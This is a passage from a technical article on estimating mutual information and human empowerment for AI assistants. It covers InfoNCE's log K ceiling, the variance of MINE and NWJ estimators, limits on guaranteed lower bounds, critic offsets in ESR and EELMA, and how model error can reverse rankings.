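$$I(X;Y) - I_{\text{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}[\log m], \qquad m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the ratio for candidate $j$. This is the sampling gap. If all the candidates were random, $m$ would average one. The true pair is always among them, however, and usually has a high ratio, which raises $m$. As Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, point out, InfoNCE is really a lower bound on a different quantity, a $K$-way form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. That divergence is below the mutual information for every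 finite $K$, unless the mutual information is zero.

An imperfect critic adds a further gap, similar to the decoder gap. This added gap is the average divergence between the true probabilities that each candidate is the right one and the probabilities implied by the critic's scores.

#### A margin that shrinks from 3.36 bits to 0.5

Suppose a large room offers 1,024 actions that each lead reliably to a different outcome, and a small room offers 100 such actions. The person uses all the actions in a room equally often, so there is no source gap. The true values are 10 bits for the large room and 6.64 bits for the small one. Assume that the critic is perfect and that $K = 64$, which caps the estimate at $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits.

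In the large room, $r$ is 1,024 for a matching pair and zero for any other. The only candidates that compete with the true one are accidental repeats of it. If $M$ of the other 63 candidates are repeats, the true pair's share of the total is $1/(1+M)$, and the estimate is

$$I_{\text{NCE}} = 6 - \mathbb{E}[\log_2(1+M)].$$

The small room has the same formula, but repeats are more common there because each candidate has a one-in-100 chance of being one.

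| Number of repeats $M$ | $\log_2(1+M)$ | Probability in the large room | Probability in the small room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.940 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.002 | 0.106 |
| 3 | 2 | under 0.001 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 2.32 | under 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Average of $\log_2(1+M)$ | | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The estimates are therefore 5.94 bits for the large room and 5.44 bits for the small one. The order is right, but the estimates are too low by 4.06 bits and 1.20 bits respectively, so the estimated margin is 0.5 bits when the true margin is 3.36.

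A modest critic error can now reverse the order. Suppose the critic stays perfect in the small room, but in the large room it gives every mismatched pair one hundredth of the true pair's weight instead of zero. Together, the 63 mismatches then have more than half the weight of the true pair, and the estimate for the large room drops to 5.25 bits, below the small room's 5.44.

Using more candidates helps. With 8,192 candidates, a perfect critic would give about 9.9 bits in the large room. But the number of scores to compute grows with the square of the number of candidates, so it rises from about 4,000 per batch to 67 million.

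#### A reversal with a perfect critic

The second comparison involves an unreliable panel with twenty on/off switches, giving $2^{20}$ settings, or about a million. The person chooses a setting at random and presses a button. Half the time a display shows the chosen setting, and otherwise it stays blank. A press conveys 20 bits when the display works and nothing when it stays blank, so the panel's true value is 10 bits. The alternative is a single switch with 16 positions, each of which reliably produces its own outcome, so its true value is 4 bits.

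Let later states be the candidates, so the critic has to pick the display that resulted from a given setting out of 64 displays. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger*, give the perfect critic for this direction, which is equivalent to the ratio $r$ up to a factor that depends only on the action and cancels out. For the panel the ratio takes three values:

- The display shows the chosen setting: $r = 0.5 / (0.5 \times 2^{-20}) = 2^{20}$.
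- The display shows some other setting: $r = 0$.
- The display is blank: $r = 0.5/0.5 = 1$, whatever the setting was.

When the panel works, the true display has a weight of about a million. About half of the other 63 displays are blank and weigh one each, which is negligible, so the press scores almost exactly 6 bits. When the panel fails, the true display is blank and weighs one, as does every other blank display in the batch. There are on average 32.5 blanks including the true one, so the press scores about $6 - \log_2 32.5$, or 0.98 bits. Allowing for the variation in the number of blanks makes it 0.99. The average over working and failed presses is

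$$\frac{6 + 0.99}{2} \approx 3.5 \text{ bits}.$$

The formula with repeats also applies to the 16-way switch. Each of the other 63 candidates has a 1/16 chance of being a repeat, so a batch has about four repeats on average. The average of $\log_2(1+M)$ is 2.18, so the estimate is $6 - 2.18 \approx 3.8$ bits. InfoNCE therefore ranks the 4-bit switch above the 10-bit panel, even with a perfect critic and no matter how much data it uses.

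| | True value | InfoNCE with 64 candidates | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 reliable outcomes | 10 bits | 5.94 bits | 4.06 bits |
| 100 reliable outcomes | 6.64 bits | 5.44 bits | 1.20 bits |
| Panel that works half the time | 10 bits | 3.49 bits | 6.51 bits |
| Reliable 16-way switch | 4 bits | 3.82 bits | 0.18 bits |

The panel scores badly because the ceiling applies to each press separately, so a working press worth 20 bits can score only 6. For the same reason, the panel can score too low even when the ceiling is above its true value. With 2,048 candidates the ceiling is 11 bits, but the panel still scores only about 6. In this example, doubling the candidates to 128 restores the right order, though only just, at 4.0 bits to 3.9. A panel with forty switches that works a quarter of the time is also worth 10 bits, but with 128 candidates it scores 2.1.

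The estimate also depends on whether the candidates are actions or later states. If they are actions, a blank display fits all 64 equally well and scores zero, so the estimate is 3.0 bits for the original panel and still 3.8 for the switch. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* gives $\log p(y \mid x)$ as a perfect critic, which is right when the candidates are actions, but its final formula compares later states. Using that critic in that formula would give an estimate of only about 1 bit for the panel, because the critic weights a blank display as heavily as the correct setting.

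#### When the ceiling matters to an assistant

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the actions, so a person with five possible moves has at most 2.32 bits per step. With 256 candidates, the sampling gap for five reliable outcomes is about 0.01 bits. The estimator's ceiling becomes important for long action sequences and continuous actions. Five such moves in a row allow up to 11.6 bits.

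ESR rewards an assistant with the difference between two critics' scores, not the InfoNCE value itself, so the ceiling doesn't cap the reward directly. It can still hamper training. Chen and colleagues show that as InfoNCE approaches $\log K$, the true pair dominates the sum, the gradients nearly cancel, and rounding errors can exceed what is left. If a critic already scores the true pair 10 nats above each of 63 mismatches, the objective is 0.004 bits below the ceiling, so further improvement can add at most that much. ESR's critics can reach this point even when the person has few moves, because they match whole situations to their futures, and the situation alone may predict the future well.

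### Estimators with no ceiling

Other lower bounds avoid the $\log K$ limit. The Donsker–Varadhan bound, named after the mathematicians who published it in the 1970s, is

$$I(X;Y) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[f(x,y)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\left[e^{f(x,y)}\right].$$

MINE, the mutual information neural estimator, trains a neural network as the critic $f$ in this formula. The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, is the simpler bound from the derivation of InfoNCE. It subtracts $z - 1$ instead of $\log z$, where $z$ is the second average.

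Both bounds are in nats. In each, the first average is over true pairs of actions and later states, and the second is over random pairings. With the critic $f = \log r$, both bounds equal the true mutual information. For any other critic, the Donsker–Varadhan bound is at least as high as the NWJ bound, since $\log z \leq z - 1$.

When sample averages replace the exact averages, the NWJ estimate remains correct on average for its bound, but the MINE estimate is too high on average relative to its bound. MINE subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is too low on average, as Wunder, Groß and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation*. An imperfect critic lowers the estimate, so *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* describes MINE's estimates as neither upper nor lower bounds.

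#### Why a few samples dominate the average

The average of $e^f$ is hard to estimate from a small sample. In the earlier example of the large room with 1,024 reliable outcomes and a perfect critic, a random pairing matches once in 1,024 times. $e^f$ is 1,024 for a match and zero for any other pairing, so the true average is exactly one, but it comes entirely from matches, which a small sample probably misses.

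With 64 random pairings, 94% of batches contain no match, so the sample average is zero and the NWJ estimate is $\ln 1024 + 1$ nats, or 11.4 bits. About 6% of batches contain one match. Their sample average is $1024/64 = 16$ instead of one, and the estimate is −11.6 bits. The estimates average 10 bits over many batches, though no single batch produces that number. MINE does worse, since in 94% of batches it would take the logarithm of zero. A trained critic never gives mismatches a weight of exactly zero, so MINE's estimate is finite in practice, but it can be far too high.

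McAllester and Stratos (2018) show in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that an event with a probability of $1/N$ is missing from $N$ samples at least a quarter of the time. If the formula contains an exponential, such an event can outweigh everything in the sample. They also found an error in the original proof that MINE gives accurate estimates from a moderate number of samples. The proof misapplied a standard inequality, and the corrected number of samples required grows exponentially with the range of the critic's scores.

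#### How fast the variance grows

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that the variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information, even if the critic is perfect. Their proof is short. Write $P$ for the distribution of true pairs and $Q$ for that of random pairings. The ratio $r$ averages one under $Q$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}_Q[r] = \mathbb{E}_Q[r^2] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_P[r] - 1 \;\geq\; e^{\mathbb{E}_P[\log r]} - 1 = e^{I} - 1.$$

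The second equality holds because weighting random pairings by $r$ turns $Q$ into $P$. The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. With $n$ independent random pairings, the variance of the NWJ estimate is therefore at least $(e^I - 1)/n$. For MINE, Song and Ermon proved the corresponding result only in the limit of many samples. Their theorem also assumes that the variance is finite.

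In the two rooms with reliable outcomes, both sides of the inequality are equal because $r$ has the same value for every true pair. With 64 pairings, the standard deviation is 5.8 bits in the large room, where the person has more control, and 1.8 bits in the small one. Reducing it to half a bit takes about 8,500 pairings in the large room and about 820 in the small one, and each additional bit of empowerment doubles the number needed.

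If an assistant compares the rooms on a single batch from each, it usually chooses correctly, because the large room's usual score of 11.4 bits is more than the small room can ever score. In about 6% of comparisons, a match turns up in the large room and the order almost always reverses, typically by more than 17 bits. These reversals are less of a problem for a one-off choice than for an assistant that learns from such estimates as rewards, because the better room occasionally gives the learning assistant a very large penalty.

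The exponential formula gives only the minimum variance. The panel that works half the time has the same 10 bits as the large room, but its ratio is $2^{20}$ for half of the true pairs and 1 for the rest. The variance of $r$ is $\mathbb{E}_P[r] - 1$, or about 524,000, compared with Song and Ermon's minimum of 1,023 for 10 bits. The estimate for the panel therefore has about 500 times the variance, although the person has exactly as much empowerment. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on simulating rare events, describes the same effect in general terms. Rare, very large weights dominate the variance, which can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite.

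The same problem arises in importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that, in a fairly general setting, the necessary and sufficient number of samples is about the exponential of the KL divergence between the two distributions. Here that divergence is the mutual information, so at 10 bits it takes about a thousand random pairings for the average of $e^f$ to become reliable at all. The rule works when the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions stays close to its average. On the panel, that logarithm is either 0 or 20 bits and never near 10, so a thousand pairings would almost always miss the matches that supply half of the average of $e^f$.

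A less accurate critic can reduce the variance. Wunder and colleagues extend Song and Ermon's result to imperfect critics and find that the variance grows exponentially with the estimated information instead of the true information. So an imperfect critic yields low-variance estimates only if those estimates are low. InfoNCE limits its estimates by design, which keeps their variance low, and *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* describes a family of bounds between InfoNCE and NWJ in which a higher limit brings more variance.

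### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

One might hope for some cleverer estimator with neither a ceiling nor a large variance. McAllester and Stratos proved that none exists if the estimate has to come with a guarantee that holds for every distribution. Suppose a procedure takes $N$ independent samples of $(X,Y)$ and returns a number $B$. Suppose also that, whatever the distribution of $(X,Y)$, $B$ is at most the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Then for any distribution and any $N \geq 50$, with a probability of at least 96%,

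$$B \leq 2\ln N + 5.$$

The guaranteed bound can therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so certifying a large mutual information takes exponentially many samples.

This is because very different situations can produce samples that look alike. Suppose a person tries 1,000 random settings of a panel and sees 1,000 different displays. That would be unsurprising whether there were ten million possible displays or ten trillion, so a guarantee that covers both cases can't exceed the lower number. The factor of two in the formula comes from the birthday problem. A sample of $N$ contains about $N^2/2$ pairs, so seeing no repeats is evidence for a number of outcomes on the order of $N^2$, but not for more.

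McAllester and Stratos also prove a tighter limit of $\ln N$ for lower bounds on a KL divergence, even when one of the two distributions is fully known. The proof replaces a fraction $1/N$ of the distribution known only from samples with the fully known one, which reduces the divergence to at most $\ln N$. But at least a quarter of the time, none of the $N$ samples comes from the part that was swapped in, so the data look exactly as they would have without the change.

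*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the $\ln N$ limit for two distributions that are both known only from samples. It concludes that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information needs $e^I$ samples. That conclusion applies to methods that treat mutual information like any other KL divergence, as MINE and NWJ do. For a method that also exploits the fact that $Q$ consists of random pairings of the same actions and states, the proven limit is the looser $2\ln N + 5$.

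The difference matters at the scale of most assistants. With 1,000 samples, $\ln N$ corresponds to 10 bits and $2\ln N + 5$ to 27 bits. Even with 50 samples, the looser limit is 18.5 bits. McAllester and Stratos had in mind quantities such as the information that two related news articles share, which can exceed a hundred bits. The general theorem does not prevent certifying the 2.32 bits of a person with five moves, but it does become an obstacle for long sequences of precise actions.

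The theorem also concerns guarantees, and an estimate without one may still be accurate and rank situations correctly. Guaranteed lower bounds alone can't prove a ranking, because to show that situation A is better than situation B, a designer needs a lower bound on A's empowerment that exceeds an upper bound on B's. Upper bounds are generally harder to obtain, and the one that *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* derives requires knowing the probabilities of the outcomes given the actions.

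#### Why extra knowledge lifts the limit

The limit applies only to guarantees that must hold for every possible distribution, so a designer who can rule some distributions out is no longer bound by it. For example, if the designer knows that an action and its outcome, both single numbers, follow a joint normal distribution, the correlation $\rho$ determines the mutual information, which is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$. When the correlation is close to one, about a hundred samples give an estimate with a standard error of roughly 0.14 bits, whether the true value is 10 bits or 30. This guarantee holds only if the distribution is in fact normal.

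Weaker assumptions about structure can also help. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, argue that when the dependence between many measured variables runs through a few hidden ones, the number of samples a neural estimator needs depends on the number of hidden variables. A household robot's data may well have this structure, since the robot sees thousands of pixels but the person's actions change only the positions of a few objects. But the assumption has to hold in every situation the robot compares. Situations with more hidden variables also need more samples, so errors can differ between situations even when the number of samples is the same.

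A known source distribution also removes the limit, because designers who choose the source don't have to estimate $H(X \mid s)$ from samples. The rest of the decoder bound is the average of $\log q$, which converges quickly when $\log q$ is bounded. McAllester and Stratos use the same fact to show that upper bounds on entropy are not subject to the limit. If the loss $-\log_2 q$ never exceeds 20 bits, 10,000 samples determine its average to within 0.27 bits with 95% confidence. Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant uses the entropy of a person's next words, which can be bounded from above in this way.

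Knowing the source distribution can allow a much higher lower bound on mutual information. For example, a designer draws the settings of a hundred-switch panel uniformly, so the entropy is 100 bits, and the display always shows the chosen setting. The decoder gives 99% probability to the displayed setting and spreads the remaining 1% over all settings, which keeps the loss below 107 bits. After 1,000 fresh presses, the designer can state with 99% confidence that the mutual information is at least about 95 bits. If the source were unknown, the general theorem would cap any such lower bound at 27 bits.

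Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2026), in *ML-PWS*, start from a known source too, but they learn the probability of the outcome given the action instead of a decoder. From this learned model $q(y \mid x)$ they compute the overall distribution of outcomes as

$$q(y) = \sum_x p(x)\,q(y \mid x),$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. They then average $\log q(y \mid x) - \log q(y)$ over measured data. The result is on average a lower bound, because the error in $q(y)$ can never exceed the error in $q(y \mid x)$ from which it was computed. If a separate network learns $q(y)$, this relation fails and the estimate can be too high.

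Reinhardt and colleagues also search for the source with the highest mutual information, which is the maximisation in the definition of empowerment. They run this search on outcomes generated by the learned model, where the guarantee no longer holds. To restore it, they propose repeating the experiment with the new source and computing the bound on the new measurements. For an assistant, this would mean asking a person to follow a randomised schedule of actions in each situation being compared.

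In effective empowerment, the source is the person's own behaviour, whose entropy designers don't know. They can fit a model of that behaviour, but the resulting estimate of $H(X \mid s)$ is on average too high, so adding it to the decoder term no longer gives a lower bound. The error is also likely to vary between situations, because some of a person's choices are harder to predict than others.

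## Why subtracting two learned scores can leave an error that varies by situation

ESR avoids the entropy problem by subtracting one critic's score from another's rather than estimating how predictable the person's behaviour is. EELMA, the estimator that Song and colleagues use for language-model agents, also subtracts one critic's score from another's. But training may determine a score only up to an added offset, and offsets that differ between situations can reverse a ranking.

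### What each critic learns

Let $f(s,x,y)$ be the score of the action critic and $g(s,y)$ the score of the state critic, which leaves out the action $x$. (For ESR, $s$ includes the assistant's own action.) EELMA trains each critic with InfoNCE, using $K$ later states as candidates. If $y_1$ is the true one, the action critic maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{f(s,x,y_1)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} e^{f(s,x,y_j)}}\right].$$

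Now add any function $h(s,x)$ to the score. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{h(s,x)}$, which cancels. The objective stays the same in every batch, so training has no reason to prefer one $h$ to another. The ideal critics are therefore

$$f = \log\frac{p(y \mid s,x)}{p(y)} + C_1(s,x), \qquad g = \log\frac{p(y \mid s)}{p(y)} + C_2(s),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ can be any functions at all. Their difference is

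$$f - g = \log\frac{p(y \mid s,x)}{p(y \mid s)} + C_1(s,x) - C_2(s).$$

As in ESR, $p(y)$ cancels, and so would any other distribution used to sample both critics' mismatched candidates. In *CCMI*, Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan (2019) prove a similar cancellation for KL divergences. The offsets remain because nothing in the objective makes $C_1$ and $C_2$ equal.

Suppose a person's effective empowerment is 0.8 bits in situation A and 0.5 bits in situation B. If $C_1 - C_2$ averages −0.2 bits in A and +0.3 bits in B, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.8 bits. The assistant then chooses B because the offsets differ by 0.5 bits, more than A's true advantage of 0.3 bits.

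This freedom is a side effect of a useful property of the ranking loss, which EELMA uses. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) compared two ways of training models that turn scores into probabilities by dividing by a normaliser, which is different for every context. A binary loss trains the model to classify a single pair as true or mismatched, and it works only if the score can absorb the logarithm of the normaliser in every context. A ranking loss has no such requirement. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) gives the same reason for using a ranking loss in reinforcement learning. The offset does no harm in a model of probabilities, since the final normalisation removes it, but EELMA and ESR subtract the scores without normalising them.

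With a binary loss or the NWJ bound, the ideal critic has no free offset, but a network too inflexible to fit the normaliser everywhere can still make errors that vary by situation.

### More candidates do not remove the offset

Song and colleagues accept that some offset may remain after training, but they state that both offsets vanish at the global optimum as $K$ grows. This is incorrect for the scores they subtract, because the cancellation holds at every $K$. In the limit of infinitely many candidates, the objective becomes

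$$\mathbb{E}[f(s,x,y)] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{p(y')}\left[e^{f(s,x,y')}\right]\right],$$

and adding $h(s,x)$ still changes both terms equally. A critic with no offset and a critic with an offset of five bits in half of all situations are both global optima. A larger $K$ only shrinks the gap between the InfoNCE value and the true mutual information. Ma and Collins likewise show that the ranking loss recovers the right conditional probabilities for any number of mismatched candidates. They contrast it with importance sampling, whose bias disappears only as that number goes to infinity.

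Since the loss doesn't determine the offsets, they depend on the starting weights, the network's design and the course of training. Song and colleagues trained EELMA with three random seeds to compare agents on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. On tasks in a shop's administration pages, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.421 bits and its GPT-4o-mini scored 0.354 with the first seed. GPT-4o-mini scored higher with the other two seeds, by 0.342 to 0.336 and by 0.371 to 0.328. Offsets could cause such reversals, but so could other training errors.

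### When the loss does fix the offset

Myers and colleagues treat $C_1$ and $C_2$ as harmless constants. This holds for ideal critics trained with ESR's symmetrised loss, apart from the problem of episodes that end early. That loss matches each present to its future and, unlike EELMA's, also matches each future to its present. Adding a function of the future changes the first matching task, and adding a function of the present changes the second. An ideal critic has to be optimal at both tasks, so its offset must be a single constant. The claim doesn't carry over to EELMA, although an appendix to the EELMA paper also calls the offsets constants.

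In practice, the symmetrised loss may constrain the offset only weakly. Suppose a critic's offset is half a bit larger in one situation than in another. If a later state is equally likely to have come from either situation, this error raises the loss on the second matching task by 0.02 bits. If the later state came from one of them with 99% probability, the error raises the loss by only 0.001 bits, so training does little to correct it.

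If two groups of situations have no later states in common, each group can have its own constant without penalty. This could happen if the data came from two separate buildings. Myers and colleagues assume, for a different theorem, that the person can eventually reach every state. If that also holds for the behaviour in the data, it rules out complete separation, but some situations may still share very few later states.

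### Neither a lower nor an upper bound

Even without offsets, subtracting two lower bounds does not give a lower bound. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the state and action together reveal about the future:

$$I(S,X;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X;Y \mid S).$$

The effective empowerment, averaged over situations, is $I(X;Y \mid S) = I(S,X;Y) - I(S;Y)$. If a lower bound on the first term (state and action together) falls short by $\delta_1$ and a lower bound on the second (state alone) falls short by $\delta_2$, their difference is $I(X;Y \mid S) - \delta_1 + \delta_2$, which is too high whenever $\delta_2$ exceeds $\delta_1$. If designers subtract raw scores instead, offsets and other errors in the two critics can make the result too high or too low.

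The result can also be negative, which need not be an error for a single pair of action and outcome. If someone presses one of the two unreliable buttons and gets the other button's outcome, the exact log ratio is $\log_2(0.3/0.5)$, or −0.74 bits. The pressed button's own outcome scores +0.49 bits, and the average weighted by probability is the true 0.12 bits. For any given situation and action, the average of the exact log ratio over outcomes is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

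Song and colleagues nevertheless found negative averages when an agent had to find a username and password and log in to a website. Valid login entries averaged 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094 bits. They explain the negative values by saying that the estimate is a lower bound and can fall below zero. But the estimate is not a lower bound, so the 0.268 bits for valid entries may be higher than the true value. The estimates are still higher for valid entries than for invalid ones, as they should be, but an error that depends on what the agent types could widen or narrow the gap.

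For the same reason, a positive estimate is weak evidence that an assistant is learning the right thing. Myers and colleagues report that ESR's estimate in a grid world quickly becomes positive during training, and they say the assistant is then rewarded for empowering the person. But a constant offset could change the estimate's sign without changing how it ranks situations, and an estimate that is positive everywhere could still rank them wrongly.

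Subtraction can work well in practice. Mukherjee and colleagues tried several ways to estimate the information that two variables share once a third is known, and a difference of two estimates was the most accurate. They then used it to test whether two variables were related, given 100 others. Counting any positive estimate as a relationship, they detected 86% of the real relationships, and 84% of their detections were correct. They used a binary loss, so their ideal critics had no free offset, and they needed only one number per dataset. Their theorem that an estimate is a lower bound with high probability applies to each term separately, not to the difference. McAllester and Stratos also recommend a difference, in their case of two entropy estimates. They acknowledge that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but it did better than the variational lower bounds in their experiments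 on artificial data.

### Subtracting two capped values

If a designer subtracts InfoNCE values instead of raw scores, the $\log K$ limit applies to both and can erase the action's contribution.

In an example with 512 equally common situations, each has two possible futures that occur nowhere else, and the person's action reliably determines which of the two happens. The situation alone gives 9 bits about the future, and the situation and action together give 10, so the person's effective empowerment is 1 bit. With 256 candidates, neither estimate can exceed 8 bits. If both reached that limit, their difference would be zero. Perfect critics give slightly less, 7.55 and 7.76 bits, because the candidates sometimes include repeats of the true future. Subtracting these estimates gives 0.21 bits instead of 1. If the situation gave 13 bits and the action still added one, the estimated difference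 would be only 0.02 bits.

The loss is greatest where futures are rare in the data. Compare one of these situations with a kitchen where the person chooses between two common futures, each of which makes up a sixteenth of all recorded later states. The person gets the intended one 89% of the time, which is worth 0.5 bits. In the kitchen the capped difference is about 0.49 bits, so it ranks above a situation where the person has twice the control. (The rare futures still make up 1/1,024 of the data each.)

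#### Little training signal about the action

Raw scores from ideal critics would give the full bit in the first example, but training may not produce such critics. A critic given the situation can already rule out almost every wrong candidate. The action helps only if the batch contains the other future of the same situation, which happens in 22% of batches. Averaged over all batches, using the action improves the matching objective by at most 0.21 bits, the same as the capped difference. When the situation alone gives 13 bits, the other future appears in only 1.5% of batches.

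When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate their ratio poorly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this problem a density chasm. They demonstrated it with an extremely narrow normal distribution and a broad one, using a classifier with a single parameter. One value of that parameter gave the exact ratio, but the best fit found by grid search was far from it, even with 10,000 samples. Exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the same effect in classifiers that distinguish images from noise, which can be very accurate without learning anything meaningful about images.

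In Rhodes and colleagues' experiments, the problem appeared when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats, or 29 bits. The 10-bit example is well below that, but they note that the divergence can easily reach hundreds of nats for high-dimensional data. They address the problem by building a chain of intermediate datasets, training a classifier between each neighbouring pair and multiplying the estimated ratios. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier is later applied to inputs unlike its training data, which can make the final ratio inaccurate. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch but found no harm from it in their experiments.

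### Normalising the scores

A designer can remove the offsets by normalising each score over its candidates before subtracting:

$$\tilde f(s,x,y_1) = f(s,x,y_1) - \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} e^{f(s,x,y_j)}\right).$$

Any $C_1(s,x)$ appears in both terms and cancels, and the same step removes $C_2(s)$ from the state critic. But the average of $\tilde f$ is the InfoNCE value, so it again cannot exceed $\log K$. In the example with 512 situations, the offsets disappear and the estimate falls from 1 bit to 0.21 bits. Song and colleagues' remark about large $K$ would be correct for these normalised scores, because with ideal critics the remaining error vanishes as $K$ grows.

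Leaving the true future out of the sum removes the limit but makes the estimate unstable. 78% of random sets of 256 futures contain no match for the person's action. With a perfect action critic, the estimate would then require the logarithm of zero, which is also the problem with MINE.

A better option is to use more candidates for normalising than for training. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* points out that the ideal InfoNCE critic doesn't depend on the batch size, so a designer can train it on small batches, although measuring a large mutual information still requires a large batch. If the critics in the example were perfect, normalising over 65,536 stored futures would give 0.99 bits. The extra computation is manageable for ESR and EELMA because their scores are inner products, so each stored future needs only one vector. More candidates cannot help if the critic never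 learned what the action does.

Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, avoid the subtraction. They draw the mismatched futures from those that could follow the same situation, so the critic can do well only by using the action. This gives a true lower bound on $I(X;Y \mid S)$, and the limit of $\log K$ applies only to what the action adds. In the example, the action adds 1 bit and the limit is 8 bits. It is hard to get enough futures for each situation, because an assistant's data may contain an exact situation only once. The simplest of the several approximations they suggest keeps ordinary mismatched futures, freezes the state critic and trains a second critic to supply what the state critic's score lacks. For any $K$, this second critic learns the right log ratio only up to a function of the state and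 action, which reintroduces the free offset.

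## How errors in the learned model change the estimate

ESR and EELMA learn from actual outcomes, but other methods generate outcomes with a learned dynamics model. A decoder bound computed in such a model is a lower bound only on the empowerment inside the model, so it may exceed the person's real empowerment.

### Model error and estimator error

Let $\hat p$ be the model's transition probabilities and $\mathcal{E}_{\hat p}(s)$ the exact empowerment inside the model. The total error then splits into two parts:

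$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) - \mathcal{E}(s) = \underbrace{\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) - \mathcal{E}_{\hat p}(s)}_{\text{estimator error}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{E}_{\hat p}(s) - \mathcal{E}(s)}_{\text{model error}}.$$

For a decoder bound, the estimator error consists of the source and decoder gaps, so on average it is zero or negative. The model error can have either sign. Suppose a person has 2 bits of empowerment. If their empowerment under the learned model is 1.5 bits and the bound is 0.5 bits below that, the errors add and the estimate is 1 bit. If their empowerment under the model is 3 bits and the bound is 1 bit below that, the errors cancel and the estimate happens to be correct.

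A better estimator can make the ranking worse if it removes an error that was offsetting the model's error. Suppose the human's true empowerment is 2 bits in room A and 1.5 in room B, and the learned model is right about A but gives B 2.5 bits. A weak decoder that loses 1.2 bits in B and none in A produces estimates of 2 and 1.3, which are in the right order. A perfect decoder produces 2 and 2.5, so the assistant chooses B.

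Jian, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions*, estimate channel capacities between brain regions and list five sources of error. Only one, a badly fitted channel or noise distribution, is model error. The other four are estimator errors: too narrow a family of source distributions, an imperfect density model, incomplete optimisation and random sampling. More computation can reduce some of the estimator errors, but it does not make the fitted channel more accurate.

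### One noise level for two rooms

The Gaussian channel shows how a reasonable-looking model can reverse a ranking. If the effect of the person's actions and the noise have covariance matrices $S$ (the signal) and $N$ (the noise), the earlier formula for normally distributed outcomes becomes

$$I(X;Y \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\left(\mathbf{1} + N^{-1}S\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. For a single number this is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+S/N)$. It is also the capacity if $S$ is the largest signal the person can produce.

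Suppose room A has a signal of 15 and noise of 1, and room B has a signal of 3 and noise of 1/21. The true empowerment is $\tfrac12\log_2 16 = 2$ bits in room A and $\tfrac12\log_2 64 = 3$ bits in room B. A designer collects equal amounts of data in both rooms and fits a model with a single noise level, which is the average of the two, 0.524.

| | Signal | True noise | True value | Value with pooled noise |
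|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 15 | 1 | 2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| Room B | 3 | 0.048 | 3 bits | 1.4 bits |

The learned model reverses the order of the rooms. It also overestimates room A's empowerment by 0.4 bits, so a tight lower bound computed in this model would be too high. More data of the same kind would not correct the ranking, because any model with a single noise level ranks the rooms by signal alone. Du and colleagues' variance proxy also assumes equal noise.

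#### Noise that the designer chooses

Some designers have to add artificial noise to keep empowerment finite. Daubt and Redder (2026) point out in *C-STEP* that empowerment is infinite in a deterministic continuous world, because infinitely many actions lead to perfectly distinguishable states. For robots that must avoid collisions, they replace empowerment with the logarithm of the volume of states the robot can reach. They justify this by adding a little noise of the same size everywhere, so their measure ignores any real differences in noise.

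Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, kept the original definition of empowerment and added normally distributed noise to simulated machines. They found that with too little noise, every state scores close to the maximum, and with too much, the effects of different actions become hard to distinguish. They could set the noise level only by trial and error.

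The chosen noise level can determine which situation has higher empowerment, and lower noise favours the one with more independent directions. Suppose a person can either slide an object along a rail, with a signal variance of 15, or move another object around a table, with a signal variance of 3 in each of two directions. With a noise variance of 1, both situations give 2 bits. With a noise variance of ¼, the table gives 3.7 bits and the rail 3.0. With a noise variance of 4, the rail gives 1.1 bits and the table 0.8.

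#### Noise with the wrong shape

A model can get the variance of the noise right and still misstate the capacity. For a single number with additive noise, Jian and colleagues derive

$$C \;\geq\; \tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N_e}\right) \;\geq\; \tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right),$$

where $N_e$ is the variance of normal noise with the same entropy as the real noise. The last expression is the value that a normal model reports, so such a model is either right or too low.

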